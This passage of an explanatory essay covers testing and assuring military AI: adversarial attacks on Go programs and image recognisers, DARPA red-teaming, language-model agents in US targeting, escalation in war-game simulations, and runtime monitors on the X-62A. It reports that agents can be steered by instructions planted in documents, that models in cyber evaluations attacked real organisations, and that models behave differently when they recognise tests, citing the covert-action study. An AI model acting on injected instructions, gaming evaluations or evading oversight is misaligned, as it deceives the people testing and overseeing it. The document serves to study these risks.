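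Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The original label remains the most common as long as this share is above one half, which is true of every disturbance smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius *r* is 1.16. The proof holds for any network and any method of attack.

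Engineers cannot know *p* exactly, but they can estimate it with the same arithmetic as for flights. If the network gives 299 noisy copies the same label, that supports a *p* of at least 0.99 at 95% confidence. Military tests usually violate the assumption that trials are independent, but it holds here because the engineers generate the noise themselves. However, the drone has to run its network 299 times for each picture, which is a lot for a small processor.

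A radius of 1.16 is small. In a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, it covers a change of about 0.0116 to every pixel, or three shades out of 256. It also covers changing one pixel from black to white, but not two. Suppose a tank fills 600 pixels and its crew throws a tarpaulin over it, changing each of those pixels by 0.3. That disturbance has a size of 7.3, more than six times the radius. To certify the label against it at the same *p*, engineers would need noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, which would make any tank unrecognisable.

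Even at the much smaller radius of 0.5, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who proved this formula in 2019, could certify correct labels for only 49% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Researchers have since developed certificates for other disturbances, such as a patch of limited size anywhere in the picture. But a proof always requires a mathematical description of *D*, and nobody has one that covers everything a crew might drape over a tank.

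### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Even a very good model can still have weak points for an opponent to find. The best evidence for this comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opposing program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opposing program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

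Their first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But a new attacker trained against the patched version found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

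KataGo normally looks ahead before it moves, and each position it examines counts as a "visit". At 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human, yet the new attacker won 97% of games against it. At ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

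The attacking program is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, and it wins only by exploiting a specific weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The attacking program won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs that it had never played in training, but such a weak player would be expected to win none.

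KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

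| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

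The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research. The table can't be used to rank the defences, because some attackers had more training than others. The defences increased the computing power needed for an attack. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round program, beat that program in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only about 4% at 4,096. Defending against an unchanging attack was easy. The nine-round program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against, but its defence did not generalise to variations on the ring that human players handle easily.

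A Go program ought to be easier to defend than a military system, since the rules of Go are exact and an opponent has only a few hundred possible moves each turn. But the attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against an exact copy of their target, which an army can rarely do. These results are therefore strong evidence that a highly skilled system is not necessarily robust, but they do not show how often an enemy would fool a drone.

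### From printed patches to field exercises

Attacks on image recognition can work in the physical world. In 2017 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a road-sign classifier misread it in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had full knowledge of the classifier. In 2019 DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme to find defences against broad classes of attack. Its researchers released test software and APRICOT, a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches meant to make a detector report an object that was not there. The photographs were taken in public places at varied distances, at varied angles and in varied light. Some of the patches still produced the intended false detection, including on some networks that their designers had not had access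 to.

Sceptics reply that such attacks are impractical in war, and DARPA partly agrees. Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. Bastian wrote in slides from the same month that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. A patch designed for one network may stop working after the network is retrained. From two kilometres away, the patch may occupy only a few pixels, and mud may obscure it. A crew with an hour to prepare would probably get better protection from branches and a camouflage net.

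These are good reasons to doubt that armies will soon paint their tanks with calculated patterns, but they don't justify trusting the average error, because nets, decoys and jamming are practical and an opponent chooses when to use them. The lack of public demonstrations is also weak evidence that no army has a working attack, since an army that had one would want to keep it secret.

SABER is meant to replace this guesswork with field exercises. A red team, a group authorised to play the enemy, will attack existing military systems with a mix of physical, electronic, cyber and AI-specific methods. The 24-month plan has two exercises of nine months each. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle by degrading its perception. In the other, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective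 Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, which classifies or scores its inputs, and so excludes language models.

Bastian's slides set out how DARPA will score the red team:

R = 1 / ( θ₁ · P + θ₂ · T + θ₃ · C )

*P* is the ground vehicle's average speed under attack divided by its average speed without attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a standard range, and the three weights θ add up to one. A higher *R* means a more effective red team. DARPA wants *R* to rise above its starting value by 10%, then 20%, then 40% over the nine months.

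Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 12 km/h under attack, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.4 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2. If the team then halves its time and cost without slowing the vehicle further, *R* rises to 2.86, a 43% increase, which meets the final goal. Cheaper attacks matter because an enemy can use more of them, but judging how vulnerable the vehicle is requires *P*, *T* and *C* separately. The slides describe 1/R as a proxy for security risk, which is odd because 1/R rises when attacks become slower, more expensive or less damaging.

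Public accounts of SABER so far describe plans and contracts, not exercise results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop techniques and tools for assessing AI-enabled battlefield systems. If the 24-month programme began with that award in February 2026, it will run until early 2028. The designers expect methods that work on both the ground vehicle and the drone to carry over to other systems, because the two differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement. This is reasonable, but two systems are a small sample.

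### What a red team's record can support

A successful red-team attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. It shows that the system can fail in a particular way, and that an enemy with the same access and skill could cause that failure with no more resources than the red team used.

In the Go experiments, Wang and colleagues ran their original attacker against the May 2023 version of KataGo, which its developers had trained on ring positions. The attacker won none of 50 games. If those games had been random trials, they would have supported a failure rate for KataGo of at most about 6%. The researchers then gave the attacker more training, equivalent to one graphics processor running for about 1,155 days. After that, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was looking further ahead than in the first 50.

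The 6% would have been a valid estimate for the original attacker, but nobody could have applied it to the next one. A red team can't draw its attacks at random from those a future enemy will make, because no list of them exists. So a red team that fails to break a system can report how hard it tried, but it can't estimate the system's probability of failure.

A record of red-team testing is useful if it is specific. "The red team found no critical weaknesses" could describe a brief, superficial test. A better entry would report that six engineers with a working copy of the drone's network spent four months on camouflage and decoys, had no access to the training data, and never got the miss rate above 15%. A commander could then compare that effort with what the enemy can probably do, and would know that the team had not looked for a backdoor.

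The result of a red-team test depends partly on the team's skill. A weak team is more likely to miss faults, so a manufacturer that picks its own red team has a reason to pick a weak one. In slides from 2025, Bastian stated that no organisation in the US Department of Defense had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that the department had no testing ground where these teams could combine physical and digital attacks.

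The Department of Defense guidebook recommends adversarial testing but warns that the testers' assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats. It also recommends that red teams keep attacking systems after they enter service. Continued testing matters because the enemy usually gains more access to a system during a war. Test results from a red team that never handled the drone are much less reassuring once the enemy has recovered one.

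## Language models and software agents in military command

The drone's network answers one narrow question about each picture. Armed forces are now also adopting language models, which can respond to almost any request in words. A language model is a learned model trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next word fragment). It can summarise an intelligence report, draft an order or propose a plan by adding one predicted word after another. A software agent combines a language model with tools, such as databases and maps, and a control program that runs the model repeatedly. An officer gives the agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps, takes them and reacts to the results.

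### From chat assistants to target options

Most of the public evidence on military use comes from the United States, and much of it from the Pentagon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that two systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the war with Iran. One was the Maven Smart System, command software that grew out of Project Maven and now has over 50,000 users. Stanley gave no error rates, so the number of targets shows how heavily the military relies on the software but not how well it works. He also did not explain which parts of Maven use language models.

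Language models have spread fastest through GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. Stanley counted over 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents, including some that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. The platform had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one for every forty users. In May 2026 the department also agreed with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on classified networks, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026). (The Department of War is the new name of the Department of Defense.)

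Military use of software agents moved closer to targeting in June. The U.S. Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department stressed that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. It also promised rigorous testing but did not describe the tests.

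The Pentagon revised US targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people now initiate them. It says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That statement is compatible with the chapter, which describes a possible future, but the doctrine gives planners a reason to prepare for less human involvement. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was also due for an update under a presidential memorandum from June.

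Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. One reason is automation bias, and another is that an officer who receives three options within seconds can compare them but may not have time to find out which option the agent left out.

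### Why a plan is harder to test than a label

A planning agent at the command post might receive the drone's marks, read weather reports, fuel stocks and intelligence summaries, and recommend which vehicles to attack first and which units to move. Unlike a picture of a tractor, which has one correct label, a battle may have several good plans and many more bad ones that read well.

Testers usually sort cases into classes and try one from each. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail when an agent proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so testers who sample one case from that class could approve the agent without seeing the dangerous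 one.

Scoring the plans is also difficult. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which such judges changed their verdicts when someone reworded the scoring instructions. In another experiment, altering an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. A judge that looks only at the final plan can also miss flaws in how the agent produced it. For example, the agent may have picked the right target using a week-old report, but relying on outdated information again could lead it to target a school.

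Language models also usually choose words partly at random. The model gives each candidate word *i* a score *zᵢ* and picks it with probability

P(i) = exp( zᵢ / T ) / Σ exp( zⱼ / T )

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing between two words whose scores differ by 1. It picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time if *T* is 1, and 99.3% of the time if *T* is 0.2. Even when *T* is 0.2, if an answer involves a hundred such choices, the chance that the model picks the higher-scoring word every time is only 51%. A single different word can change the rest of the answer, because the model bases every later word on it.

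At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the highest-scoring word, but Richard and colleagues note that repeated runs can still differ under settings that users expect to be deterministic. Even at zero temperature, the output can also depend on how a request is worded. If one captain types "enemy armour near the bridge" and another types "hostile tanks by the crossing", the model receives different inputs and may produce different plans.

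Testers control less of a test when an agent can use tools, because the agent decides which sensors and databases to consult and therefore what information it works from. If it consults different sources in fog than in clear air, testers may be unable to tell whether the fog or the choice of sources made its plan worse. Whatever the agent reads can also change what it does, because language models do not reliably separate information from instructions. An enemy could leave behind a document with an instruction to ignore a certain valley. Tests of agents with tools can also do real harm. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in cybersecurity evaluations had attacked real organisations.

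The agent also changes after its test because suppliers release new versions of their models. An analysis from Fudan University describes continuous upgrading as part of the new US arrangement. The military may also change suppliers, and tests of one company's model are weak evidence about another's. The military used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran, but the company fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it is not among the seven firms in the May agreements.

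An agent with a memory can change from day to day even without a software update. For example, if the night shift's agent infers that a column of lorries is carrying ammunition and stores that inference beside the actual sightings, the officer who takes over in the morning may not be able to tell the inference from the sightings. The software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

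### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planning agent acts as expected at 98% of steps and that a task takes 50 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them go as expected is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

To complete 99% of 50-step tasks without an unexpected step, the agent would have to act as expected at 99.98% of steps. By the formula for trials without a failure, testers would need about 14,900 successful steps in a row to support that figure at 95% confidence. They could instead support the 99% figure directly by running 299 complete tasks without an unexpected step, which would take 14,950 steps. Testing the steps separately therefore saves only about 50 steps, and the result applies to whole tasks only if the steps are independent.

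An agent's errors at different steps are probably not independent, since each step's output becomes part of the next step's input. If an agent gets an average of 98% of steps right in fifty-step tasks, the share of tasks it completes without error could be anything from zero to 98%. It is zero if every task contains exactly one bad step. It is 98% if the agent gets every step wrong in one task out of fifty, perhaps because it misread the map at the start, and makes no errors in the others. An agent may also notice a bad step and correct it, so some imperfect tasks still end well. Testers can find out which pattern applies only by running whole tasks and recording every step.

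### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers began to test language models in war games when the Pentagon first showed interest in using the models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which one model at a time played all eight countries in a fictional world for 14 turns. On each turn, each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, and did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

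To measure escalation, they gave each action a weight and added up the weights for each country on each turn. A peaceful step counted −2, a violent one 28 and a nuclear one 60. These are the averages for the neutral scenario, in which no country had attacked another before the game began:

| Model | Escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% | 0% |
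| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

GPT-4-Base lacked the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, so it is a poor guide to commercial products. Comparing Llama-2-Chat with GPT-4 is more useful. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average score in the table, partly because it took fewer actions, yet it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4's average score was more than twice as high, although it took no violent actions. An army that chose the model with the lowest average score would therefore have chosen Llama-2-Chat.

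Nuclear actions made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, but that came to an average of 1.2 in every two simulated weeks. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when this would happen.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models that advised the US president, in free-form text, during a simulated crisis with China over Taiwan. In each of 20 simulations, each model answered the same prompt 20 times, and the researchers compared all 190 pairs of answers. The inconsistency score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate it, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17,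 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning.

All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended spending $200 million to speed up automated defences for the task force and allowing crews to use flares and sound cannon against Chinese militia boats.

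Lowering the temperature to 0.2 made the answers more alike, but some differences in meaning remained. For most of the models tested this way, rewording the prompt at zero temperature without changing its meaning caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2 did. So an army can't make a model's answers consistent just by turning off the randomness, because officers may phrase the same question differently.

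Inconsistent advice is not necessarily bad. Two experienced admirals might also disagree about the destroyer, and the experiment had no human group for comparison. The score measures how much the answers differ in meaning, not whether either is sensible. But a commander who asks once and receives one confident plan would not know that a second request might have produced the opposite advice.

All these models are now obsolete, and the results are little evidence of the error rates of current ones. But newer models still raise the same concern. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline,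 so testers who had tried only open-ended games would have thought it the safest of the three.

Payne ran few games, and their rules made nuclear threats a normal part of play, so the 95% figure can't be used to predict what would happen in a real crisis. The effect of the deadline is more useful to testers because it shows that one ordinary change to the scenario can reverse a judgement about a model.

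### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a tank recogniser, a language model may infer from a prompt that it is being tested, because its training data includes text about war games, safety tests and evaluation methods. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results do not represent what it will do in use.

Let *q* be the share of tests that the model recognises, *r* its failure rate in those tests and *u* its failure rate in the rest. The testers will measure

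measured rate = q · r + (1 − q) · u

Suppose the model recognises 80% of tests as tests, and fails 0.1% of those and 5% of the others. Its measured failure rate is 1.08%, but if it never mistakes real work for a test, it will fail 5% of the time in the field.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a large set of tests. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the edited version treated the situation as a test and more common if it did not. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

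In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found so much evaluation awareness that Apollo declined to give a formal verdict on the model's behaviour. These were civilian tests, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for a military agent. Crisis simulations may be especially easy to recognise as tests, though, because they often have invented countries, tidy briefings and a dramatic incident in the first paragraph.

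Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or slip test cases into an agent's everyday work. They can also compare how the agent behaves in tests with how it behaves in service. None of these methods is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A model might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise and recommend risks that it would otherwise avoid.

### A review of tests for command agents

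Richard and colleagues asked how far existing test methods can support confidence in agents used for command. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. For example, testers assume that a system's goal stays fixed and that evidence remains valid until somebody declares a change. They argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

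The review goes on to suggest measurements that could recover some of the lost confidence:

| Question | Proposed test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How much does behaviour vary between runs? | Repeat a task with the same model, tools and starting memory | A steady average can hide tasks with very unstable results |
| Has the agent changed since approval? | Give a frozen copy some of the live inputs and compare | A difference does not show which version is right |
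| Did its memory cause the change? | Alter the stored memories and compare with a copy that has none | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Where did an error begin? | Plant a known fault and follow it from agent to agent | Testers learn only about the kinds of fault they plant |

Testers have to measure how much an agent's plans vary from run to run before they take the other measurements. If the plans vary widely, a difference between the live agent and its frozen copy may be due to chance. The paper cites a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers of such a design could not be sure that the coordination had any effect.

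Groups of agents also need testing as groups. In one experiment that the review describes, an attacker who used two models together obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone produced it less than 3% of the time. A planning agent that delegates fuel, strikes and reconnaissance to three assistants can fail even without an attacker. Each assistant may return a sound plan based on a different timetable, and the conflict appears only when somebody combines the plans.

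The review's arguments are persuasive, but its evidence is indirect. Richard and colleagues worked from public documents and about a dozen interviews with people they knew, and did not test any agents. Many of the methods they recommend come from recent preprints about civilian software. Classified programmes may already do some of what the paper finds missing. The paper also does not assess human supervision, the safeguard the Pentagon emphasises most when it describes Agent Network.

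### Two systems that neither side can test together

An army could test its own software agent thoroughly and still not know how the agent will behave against an enemy's. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, while the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made commercial sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% per round, and the higher price eventually passed $23 million.

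Military agents could interact in the same way. Suppose Blue's agent recommends *a* drones on patrol for every Red drone it detects, and Red's recommends *b* drones for every Blue one. If both staffs follow the advice, each full round multiplies the number of drones by

a · b

With *a* at 1.3 and *b* at 0.95, the factor is 1.235, so 20 drones become about 165 after ten rounds. If *b* were 0.7, the factor would be 0.91 and the numbers would shrink. Blue's testers know *a* but not *b*, so they can't tell whether the numbers will grow or shrink. If they test their agent against a fixed force of 20 Red drones, it will recommend 26 and stop, which looks stable.

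Officers could break the cycle by refusing to send more drones, but each increase would look like a reasonable response to the one before. They would also have little time to consult if both agents updated their advice every few minutes.

War games between language models are the closest available substitute for a joint test. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, every model tended to build up its countries' forces over time, even though disarmament was an option. But in each simulation all eight countries ran on the same model, so the experiment shows how a model reacts to copies of itself. Payne matched different models against one another, which is closer to the real problem, but he could choose commercial models that anyone can use, whereas Blue doesn't know which model Red has, what instructions Red has given it or which tools it can use.

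Blue can build a stand-in for Red's agent from intelligence reports and watch how Red's forces behave in exercises. Both are worth doing, but Red could keep some of its agent's instructions secret for use only in war, as armed forces already do with some radar settings. Red could also behave cautiously in peacetime to mislead Blue's testers. If Red gave Blue a copy of the real agent, a joint test would be possible, but Blue could also use the copy to search for ways to make the agent fail.

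## Operating limits, monitors and assurance cases

An army that cannot test a system in every condition can restrict its use to a few of them. Engineers can then add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system during operation and stops or overrides it when it crosses a limit. These measures don't improve the learned model, but they reduce what testers have to prove about it.

### How limits shrink the test plan

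The CCW drafts recommended limits on area, duration, target types and the number of engagements. Each limit removes different conditions from the drone's test plan.

A limit on where the drone may fly determines which terrain the tests must cover. If it may fly only over twelve square kilometres of surveyed farmland, testers can leave out harbours, forests and towns. They can also find out which vehicles local farmers drive and put the same models on the test range.

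A limit on duration keeps the light and much of the weather roughly constant, since a forty-minute flight that starts at noon will end before dusk. It also gives the scene less time to change after the commander's last check. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters the area every four minutes, and the drone wrongly attacks 2% of those it sees. In forty minutes it will see ten, for an average of 0.2 wrong attacks per flight. A ten-minute limit lowers that average to 0.05.

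Limiting the types of target reduces the number of distinctions the network has to make. If the drone may attack only tanks, its makers can take rocket launchers off the target list, and the drone will then attack the lorry loaded with drainpipes only if the network mistakes it for a tank.

A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage from a repeated error. It also reduces the number of difficult scenes that testers have to cover. The first attack leaves smoke, a burning wreck and perhaps people running to help, but a drone that may attack only once never has to pick a target in those conditions. The limit has to apply to the combined total for all drones sent to the area, since fifty drones with the same neural network make the same mistakes.

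The test plan described earlier had ten factors with three levels each, which made 59,049 combinations. Suppose the limits fix six of the factors at one level each. That leaves 3⁴ = 81 combinations, which testers could fly once each in about eight days instead of 16 years. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1% in every combination, they would still need 24,219 flights without a failure, which would take more than six years. The army can rule out night flights, but it doesn't control some of the remaining factors, such as the enemy's use of smoke or camouflage nets during the day.

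### What limits cost and how they fail

Operating limits rule out useful missions. Suppose a drone is restricted to daylight and half the enemy's tanks move by day, so the drone can reach half of them. If the enemy works out the restriction and moves nine tanks in ten at night, the drone can reach only a tenth. Commanders will be most tempted to waive the limit when the enemy attacks after dark, even though the drone has not been tested in those conditions.

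How much an operating limit reduces a weapon's usefulness depends on the weapon. A ship's air-defence gun has to work at any hour, so a short time limit would defeat its purpose. But allowing it to fire only at fast objects approaching over open sea would make it only slightly less useful.

A limit is also useless if nobody notices when the weapon crosses it. A drone can reliably check a time limit against its own clock. Its position is less certain, because an opponent can jam or spoof satellite navigation. A rule such as "no attack with civilians within 200 metres" is harder still to check, because the drone needs a recogniser to find the civilians, and that recogniser may fail in the same dust as the first one. Monitoring limits would also miss the case of the convoy with roof cages, which crosses none of them.

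Makers of self-driving cars can define their operating limits in terms of weather, road class and speed. Richard and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify a contested military operation that well. They suggest trusting a planning agent at a command post only in a specific role and under stated assumptions. For example, an army might approve the agent to advise one brigade on fuel, but require new tests before it proposes targets.

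### A simple controller that takes over

A runtime monitor needs a safe condition, a simple controller that can bring the system to it, and a rule for when that controller takes over. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this arrangement a deterministic "wrapper" around the system under test.

Suppose the monitor has to keep the drone inside its area. Twenty times a second, it reads the drone's position, speed and heading, and calculates where the drone would go if the simple controller took over immediately and made a level turn away from the boundary. The network keeps control while there is enough room for that turn. When room runs short, the monitor cuts off the network's commands and the simple controller makes the turn.

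The radius of a level turn at speed *v* and bank angle φ is

R = v² / (g · tan φ)

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is 92 metres. If the drone takes half a second to respond, it covers another 15 metres first, so the monitor must act at least 107 metres from the boundary.

Engineers can check this rule without knowing anything about the network, but the rule is only as accurate as its model of the drone. A tailwind of ten metres per second, which the formula ignores, would carry the drone nearly 60 metres further. The guidebook also warns that safety boundaries with many dimensions are hard to define and to check in real time, and that the monitor itself needs verification and validation.

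Software agents can have monitors too. Richard and colleagues describe precise rules about, for example, which actions need prior authorisation. A checker applies these rules when the language model's output becomes a command to a tool, and blocks any command that breaks a rule.

### Safety for a weapon already in flight

A self-driving car can usually pull over, but a weapon in flight has no equally harmless option. A drone that breaks off an attack still carries a warhead, and its battery is running down. It could fly home and land armed among its own troops, circle until someone decides what to do, or come down in a field, where a child may find the explosive or the enemy may recover a working copy of its neural network.

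A missile a few seconds from impact can only change where it lands. Aircrews who guide bombs by laser sometimes move the laser spot to open ground when a civilian appears, which works only if open ground is within reach and there is enough time to steer. An army that wants a monitor to divert a weapon this way has to choose the open ground before launch and check that it is still empty.

Not attacking can also be dangerous. If a monitor wrongly stops an air-defence battery from firing, an incoming missile may kill the people the battery was protecting. The fallback therefore has to suit the weapon and the stage of its flight, and testers should check it as thoroughly as the attack.

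### The X-62A test aircraft

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that carries a safety pilot. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) dates the first such flights to December 2022. In September 2023, the aircraft flew dogfights against a human-flown F-16 over two weeks, with the two sometimes only 2,000 feet apart. The safety pilots could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

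The controllers had trained in billions of simulations, where they consistently beat human pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the team added one before the live flights. A human pilot would not need to be told about this limit. The Australian defence magazine ADBR reports that the early flights also differed somewhat from the simulations.

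Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights. By the formula for trials without a failure, 21 flights without a takeover support a takeover rate of at most 13%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. The Air Force has kept the dogfight results secret. The commandant of its test pilot school said there was no pathway to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The flights are good evidence that a team can test a learned controller safely under close supervision, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform alone.

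Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a separate test of a runtime monitor on the same aircraft. Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The monitor blended it gradually with the pilot's commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · fallback

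λ = exp( −β · h )

Here *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have left if the fallback took over immediately, and β sets how early the monitor intervenes. If β is 0.5, the fallback has 2% of the control when *h* is 8, 37% when *h* is 2, and all of it when *h* reaches zero.

The monitor passed all 14 test points and kept the jet within its altitude and position limits. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The model also treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind, so the mathematical guarantee strictly applies only to that simplified jet. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed as control passed back and forth. The monitor also intervened well above the floor, which would restrict how freely a fighter could manoeuvre. Some tests led to rapid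 losses of speed, which none of the limits covered, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

A learned controller may push against the limits differently from a person. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related monitor in charge of a neural network, but only in simulation. In April 2026, learned controllers on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another jet 27 times in eight flights. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that a parallel programme tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, but gives no results for those rules. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the AI reliable but does not give the number of attempts needed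 to calculate a success rate.

### When the network and its monitor fail together

The monitors on the X-62A guard against bad flying. A drone that attacks a school bus in the permitted area, at the permitted height, would not trigger them. Suppose its makers add another monitor that compares each target with the picture from a heat sensor and blocks the attack if the two disagree. Let *e* be the rate of hazardous errors by the network and *c* the share of those errors that the monitor catches. The rate of errors that get through is

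e · (1 − c)

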